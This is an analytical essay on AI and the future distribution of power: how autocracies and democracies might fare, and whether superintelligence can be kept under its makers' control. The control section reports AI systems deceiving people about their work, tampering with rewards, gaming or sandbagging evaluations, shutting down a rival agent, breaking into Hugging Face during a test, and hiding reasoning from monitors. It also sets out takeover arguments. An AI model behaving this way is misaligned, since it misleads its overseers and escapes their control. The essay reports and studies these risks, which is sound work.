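Several companies may go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report using AI in much of their own research and development. Chan and colleagues also cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. Since the efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every 4.5 months, a four-month lag is a 1.9-fold gap in efficiency. But if it doubled every month, the same lag would be a 16-fold gap. A downloaded model also gives people little power if they have few chips to run it on.

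No country can make advanced chips alone without a large loss of output. Countries that supply essential parts could threaten to withhold them unless the leader in AI shared its models. But this threat works only while the leader needs new chips. If software improvements alone could produce an intelligence explosion, the leader might have superintelligence before a chip shortage slowed it down.

Rival governments might also act before the leader became too strong. Suppose a government sees a 40% chance that the leader will dominate it, and thinks a war to prevent this would be 30% as bad as being dominated. If the war were certain to succeed, the government would have a reason to attack. If the leader could credibly reduce the chance to 20%, waiting would be better. Forethought therefore recommends that any project likely to become a world government share major benefits with outsiders and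 give them credible guarantees of sovereignty. The threat of attack might keep power divided, but it could also start an unwanted war.

Members of a winning coalition would also have reason to fear being left behind. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the world economy. Any 51 could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that no bloc outgrow the rest. Forethought doubts that this foresight would always prevent a bloc from forming, because a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold it together.

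### Could autocracies outgrow democracies?

Most of the richest countries are democracies. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump's personalist rule* notes that the exceptions are mostly small and, apart from Singapore, depend heavily on natural resources. The pattern was even stronger 25 years ago, before China had caught up as much as it has now.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracies have done well. One study found that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20%. Democracies have also won an unusually large share of their wars and handled information better than centralised states such as the Soviet Union. Whether they are more innovative is disputed. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies tended to innovate less, but other studies found no such link.

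AI could remove some of the advantages democracies have over dictatorships. Von Knebel sees no obvious reason why machines would do better research in a democracy. Automated weapons don't need motivated soldiers, and AI could process the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. But democracies seem to win wars partly because they choose them carefully. Opponents of a war can speak out, and leaders who lose one may lose the next election. Superintelligent advice would not give a dictator the same reasons for caution.

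Autocracies might also grow faster by saving more, as MacAskill and Moorhouse warn, or by ignoring environmental rules. Suppose all income comes from capital, and a democracy that saves 40% of its income starts out twice as large as an autocracy that saves 80%:

| Return on capital | Democracy's growth | Autocracy's growth | Autocracy catches up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 2% | 4% | 36 years |
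| 50% a year | 20% | 40% | 4.5 years |

At the higher return, the autocracy could overtake a democracy within a single parliamentary term. The type of government doesn't determine the outcome, since voters could agree to save more and a dictator might waste the money on palaces or wars. Democracies would be safer if they started with a larger share of the world economy and traded mainly with each other.

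### Four possible regimes

| | What it needs to arise | What it needs to last |
|---|---|---|
| One world authority | A decisive lead, or an agreement between the major powers | Control of all the most advanced AI, and no split among the people in charge |
| Rival AI states | Leads that are too short to be decisive | Defences good enough that nobody gains by striking first |
| Corporate rule | A monopoly on the best AI, and a government that can't or won't step in | Armed force of its own, or a state that depends on it |
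| Renewed democracy | Reforms made while people still have leverage | Checks on whoever controls the government's AI, and protection from foreign attack |

These can overlap, because a world authority or a group of rival states could be democratic.

A world government formed by agreement could be very different from one formed by conquest. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to lead the first AGI project, under temporary rules that members must renegotiate after some years. It suggests giving each country a fixed number of votes, roughly in proportion to its population, so that no country can gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. But fixed votes become unfair as populations change. If two countries start with equal populations and equal votes, and one grows ninefold while the other stays the same size, each citizen of the larger country would have a ninth of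 the influence of a citizen of the smaller one.

Forethought argues that expanding a limited coalition to include every country would add relatively little, because going from one ruler to 100 million voters widens representation far more than going from 100 million to eight billion. This is a reason to fear autocracy more than a limited coalition, but under such a coalition most people would still have no vote in a government that could overrule their own.

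A world of rival AI states needs the least coordination to arise, but it may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a leading power might go to war when it saw a rival about to overtake it, and faster growth would make rivals overtake each other more often. Treaties enforced by machines might help, provided each side could check what the other's machines would do.

A company could gain power by providing services that governments now provide. In an interview for Forethought, the economist Sam Hammond discusses how a collapse in transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing deals, could encourage private alternatives to government functions. Customers could switch providers if several companies offered to settle disputes or provide security, but a monopoly would leave them no choice and give power to its chief executive or largest shareholders, whom the public can't vote out.

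**Renewed democracy.** Democracy would have to survive ambitious leaders at home and less scrupulous governments abroad. Waiting is risky because only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they have begun to turn autocratic, according to research cited by von Knebel. Legal limits on a government's AI could restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide when they refuse illegal orders. If the AI also refused such orders, a plot by ten people would fail unless they could change its instructions.

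## Is it reasonable to assume that superintelligence would be safely managed?

Predictions about who would own the wealth or hold power after superintelligence depend on the assumption of safe management, which is that superintelligence arises and stays under its creators' control. A dictator with an automated army and a public fund that owns half the AI industry both need machines that follow instructions. If the machines pursued their own aims, the army might not obey and the fund might never receive a dividend.

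### Where the assumption enters

Ishizaki and Sugiyama assume that superintelligence would be safely managed. They discuss work and class only in a world that has achieved "superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping control of AI more intelligent than people. They do mention signs of trouble. A 2024 study by Denison and colleagues found that language models sometimes flattered people, lied or tampered with their own rewards, though less than 0.1% of the time. Even a rate that low would matter at scale. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. If AI did the work of one million researchers, and one working day in a thousand went wrong, there would be 1,000 failures a day.

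Economic models build in the assumption of safe management by crediting all of capital's income to its owner. If a data centre earns $100 million a year, the models credit the owner with $100 million. But if the AI diverted $30 million to its own aims, the owner would get $70 million. If it took over the data centre, the owner would get nothing, even though output might stay the same.

### Five claims in one

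Safe management combines at least five claims:

1. The AI does what its makers intend.
2. It keeps doing so as AI systems build their own successors.
3. Nobody steals or misuses it.
4. Its makers' aims are acceptable to everyone else.
5. There is time to correct mistakes.

Even if each of the five claims is likely to be true, it may be unlikely that all of them are. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be only 33%. The claim about successors also depends on every generation staying obedient. If each generation had a 99% chance of staying as obedient as the last, the chance of getting through 50 generations without a failure would be about 61%. At one generation a week, 50 generations would take less than a year.

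But the claims aren't independent, because each is more likely to hold if the developer is careful. Suppose three quarters of developers are careful and each claim holds for them 95% of the time, while for the careless quarter each holds only 35% of the time. Each claim still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 58%, rather than the 33% it would be if they were independent. Making one claim more likely to hold can also make another less likely. Restricting access to the AI to prevent theft may also shut out the public, which makes it easier for its makers to impose their aims.

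Time to correct mistakes can also make up for failures elsewhere. If the other four claims each had an 80% chance of being true and were independent, there would be a 41% chance that all four were true. If developers had time to catch and repair three quarters of the failures, the chance for each claim would rise to 95%, and the chance for all four to 81%. The case for safe management therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

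### Do today's systems do what their makers intend?

Anthropic still rates the risk from its own models as low, but it has become less confident over the past year. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. In deliberately extreme tests, its Claude Mythos 5 model had misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent.

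METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment in October and questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR's main reason was the models' limited abilities. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to how well training had shaped the models' aims. That main reason would not apply to superintelligence, which by definition would not have those limits.

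In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger similarly considered most current language models fairly well aligned, meaning that they behave roughly as their makers intend, but was still very worried about future ones.

Some measurements have improved. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports automated scores for misaligned behaviour from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Lower is better, and among four recent Claude models the score falls with size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan adds that the comparison is hard to interpret because models have become better at noticing when they are being tested.

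Models that manipulate their test results could distort most of the evidence on AI safety. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes Anthropic's concern that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. A model might likewise score well on a safety test only because it detected what the examiners wanted.

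An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite pattern. All six models studied respected warnings less often in a test than in similar real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Many had guessed wrongly what the test was for. Models respected the warnings 61% of the time when they worked out that they should, but only 23% of the time when they thought they should resist malicious instructions hidden in their material.

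So tests can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. They still have some use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in this test also tended to do better in real work. But a test that can rank today's models doesn't establish how a much more capable one would behave.

Developers monitor AI while it works, often by having another AI read its actions and written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

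Models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI likewise finds the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Kaplan is more hopeful about existing methods and thinks monitors can keep tracking specific kinds of misconduct if developers make the monitors more capable along with the models they watch.

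A deeper problem is that nobody can safely test an AI in the situations that matter most. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes safe situations from dangerous ones, in which an AI that went rogue would have a real chance of succeeding. Developers can train and test an AI in safe situations, but it must then behave well in dangerous ones. Similarly, leaving $50 on the counter to test a new bank cashier reveals little about what the cashier would do with an unguarded vault. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and may change a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

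AI systems have already acted against their operators' wishes outside the laboratory. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a separate incident at AISI, agents took sustained action against real people during a test. AISI paused its riskiest tests and has since tightened its security, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

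Whether these incidents count as losing control depends on the definition. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended, so for a while nobody was directing or stopping those agents. People did regain control, but they might not have against a superintelligence.

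### Would control survive an intelligence explosion?

When AI does most of the research, people may have neither the time nor the expertise to check it. AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister about this in a letter of 30 November, reported by Inc. Russia. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can review, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of AI. OpenAI's researchers each already supervise agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work per day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. AISI's leaders add that they have no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control more powerful systems, and that they don't know when or how much progress will accelerate.

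An AI could also introduce errors deliberately. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could "poison" the development of its successors, for instance by giving them its own aims. OpenAI cautions that what justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next, so evidence about earlier models would be of limited help in finding such a fault.

The main hope is that AI will speed up safety research too. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research central to solving the problem, and Chan and colleagues accept that it could help. Suppose a new generation of AI now takes 12 months to develop, and making it safe takes 6 months of work during that time. If AI makes development ten times as fast, a new generation arrives every 1.2 months, so safety work must become at least five times as fast to keep up. If it becomes only three times as fast, it takes 2 months, and each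 generation is finished before it has been made safe.

Nobody knows which of these is more likely. A computer can quickly check the results of some safety research, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave, and AI should get better at that work fast. But it is hard to check whether a model would stay loyal if it had a real chance to take power, so AI could produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong.

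Paul Christiano, who helped to invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects this to go badly unless developers change course. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards models for high scores, so it produces models that want high scores.
2. Such models sometimes cheat or deceive people to get them.
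3. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.
4. A sufficiently capable model might see people as an obstacle and try to take over.

Christiano thinks that the agents that broke into Hugging Face followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would. Mainly the last step was missing, because they did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or try to seize full control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and hopes that it is much lower in practice. He stresses that no model or historical comparison supports any particular number.

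In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers train AI without understanding what the training produces, so a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would almost certainly have aims that its makers didn't choose. It would use the resources people need to live in pursuit of nearly any such aims. On this view, careful testing doesn't help much, because if a superintelligence failed its first real test, there would be no chance to correct the mistake.

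The evidence from 2026 supports the early steps of this argument much better than the final one. Models do cheat for higher scores, and making them more capable has not stopped this. But cheating on a test does not imply a goal of ruling the world, and no system has yet shown such a goal. The same evidence provides little support for optimism, since it concerns systems that people could still stop. Safe management is therefore possible, but nobody can currently show that it is likely, and the evidence for it weakens with each generation of AI-built successors.

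### Thieves, and the makers' own aims

An AI that obeyed perfectly would also obey anyone who stole it. A thief can steal a model by copying it, which leaves the owner with the original but also with a competitor who paid nothing for the research. The thief would still need chips to run the copy, as does anyone who downloads an open model.

Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The number of issues is hard to interpret, because AI that finds more flaws also lets a company fix more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers the number typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry. If he is right, less diligent companies may have similar numbers of undiscovered flaws.

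Obedience also gives the public no protection from the people in charge, and it makes an AI more dangerous if their aims are bad. Under broken communism, they use AI to rule everyone else. An AI with some ethics of its own might refuse to help, and ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 has resisted tasks it judged harmful even when it had permission to do them. But this independence also makes a model less predictable and harder for its makers to control.

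Nobody in particular need have bad aims for this claim to fail. In Pueyo's scenario, competition between firms is enough.

### Which decisions could wait for a superintelligence?

If developers built a superintelligence that reliably helped people, it could presumably design better taxes and treaties than we can, so spending much time on them now might seem wasteful. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. For example, they see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology until later.

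Three kinds of problem could not be left for a superintelligence to solve. The first kind arrives before the superintelligence does. For example, an ambitious politician might seize control of a country with the help of AI that was good at surveillance but not yet superhuman. When a superintelligence arrived, the politician would control it, and nobody else could ask it to restore democracy.

Some solutions also take years to put in place. Countries need time to negotiate a treaty, and voters have to wait for an election to replace a bad leader. Rules set early can last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major international agreement on outer space has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and they expected important new agreements by about 2027.

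Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and controlling everything. Its rival offers a deal that guarantees the country 20% of the world's resources whoever wins. If the value of resources rises with their square root, a guaranteed 20% is worth 45% as much as having them all, while a 20% chance of having them all is worth only 20% as much, so the country should take the deal. Once it has won, it gains nothing by signing because it already has everything. The deal also needs a means of enforcement, because the winner would benefit from breaking it.

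People could delay some problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now. This would leave time to consult a superintelligence about who should own other stars before anyone claimed them.

They also want people to decide early what kind of advice a superintelligence should give. It might tell politicians what they want to hear and help them stay in office, or it might challenge them and refuse to serve purely selfish ends. Even good advice could be useless if officials didn't trust it or procurement rules kept them from using it.

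Relying on a superintelligence for advice could gradually turn into handing it power. A minister who was wrong nine times out of ten when overruling it would soon stop doing so. The minister would still sign every order, but the superintelligence would in effect be governing. thezvi, in *AI #197*, opposes giving the future to AI but expects strong pressure to do so once superintelligence exists, because every known alternative looks worse in some way. He concludes that people shouldn't keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan for even an obedient one.

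### Slowing down and keeping watch

Several proposals aim to make safe management more likely, mostly by giving people more time or more information. Companies use their best models internally before anyone outside knows about them, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast their systems are improving, and any incidents involving internal AI.

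In November 2026, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments before training, independent tests, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Regulators could block a model from internal use as well as from sale. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model much more capable than its predecessors to help develop the next one.

Such a wait sets a minimum generation time, so capability could no longer reach infinity by a fixed date in Ord's model. A wait of 75 days would allow at most about five generations a year. If each doubled the efficiency of AI software, the gain over a year would be 32-fold, which is still very fast. Anthropic is voluntarily experimenting with a wait of 14 days, which would allow 26 generations a year and, with the same doubling, a 67-million-fold gain. AI development is not that close to either limit at present, because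 training a leading model can take three months. Anthropic would let a new model work on safety during the wait once the company had cleared it for internal use, which could help safety research catch up.

Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He argues that voluntary measures aren't enough, since a single careless company could put everyone at risk.

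Critics doubt that Anthropic would keep its own promises. Earlier in 2026, it dropped a commitment to pause if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the replacement policy as a plan the company can change at any time. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin points out that Anthropic is also spending heavily to speed up AI research. Amodei replies that companies at the frontier have more influence over safety standards, and that Anthropic has given up revenue by holding back a powerful model until it had better safeguards. From the other direction, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

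Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on a speed limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Kaplan objects that this would restrict the wrong models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on a general index of ability (137 against 149). A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A limit might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of ability and of whether a model can evade monitoring.

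In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. While the letter seeks the means to slow down later, Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters.

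Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and no national law can bind both. But AISI's leaders think AI research could speed up considerably that same year, so an agreement might come too late. They also warn that outsiders often can't check whether developers follow their own safety rules, a problem that principles alone wouldn't solve.

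The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make safe management unnecessary in the United States if everyone obeyed it, but it would not stop developers elsewhere. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so an American ban might delay superintelligence by only about a year if China continued development. That year could still be valuable if countries used it to negotiate a wider ban.

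Laws also depend on the people who carry them out. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 because he thought AI companies weren't nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees with him that rules need a culture of safety behind them, since people determined to get around a rule usually can.

### Which predictions survive if the assumption fails?

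The answer differs for each of the five claims:

| What goes wrong | Predictions that fail | Predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|
| The AI doesn't do what its makers intend | Owners collect the income, and the holders of superintelligence rule | Human work loses most of its market value, and people lose political leverage |
| Later generations stop obeying | Fortunes, public funds and regimes last for centuries | The early effects on wages and ownership |
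| Somebody steals or misuses the AI | One group keeps everyone else below a technological ceiling | The price of compute limits wages, and people with more chips earn more |
| The makers' aims are unacceptable to others | Abundance reaches everyone | The results on wages and growth, and the possibility of broken communism |
| There is no time to correct mistakes | Later governments can tax, redistribute or renegotiate | The case for spreading ownership and settling rights early |

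Most of these failures would not change the predictions about human work, which depend on what machines can do rather than on who controls them. A disobedient superintelligence could still write the letters and drive the vans. But it would remove Restrepo's lower bound on total wages, which assumes that workers are free to set up a zone without AI. It would also undermine the argument from comparative advantage, because people gain from trade with a more productive partner only if that partner prefers trading with them to taking their land and energy.

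The timing of the failure matters too. If AI systems became unreliable before they could do most jobs, employers would have good reason to keep human workers. A firm that can't trust an AI with its payroll still needs an accountant, even if the AI does well on accounting tests. The worst case for both workers and owners is an AI that seems trustworthy until the economy depends on it, and only then fails.
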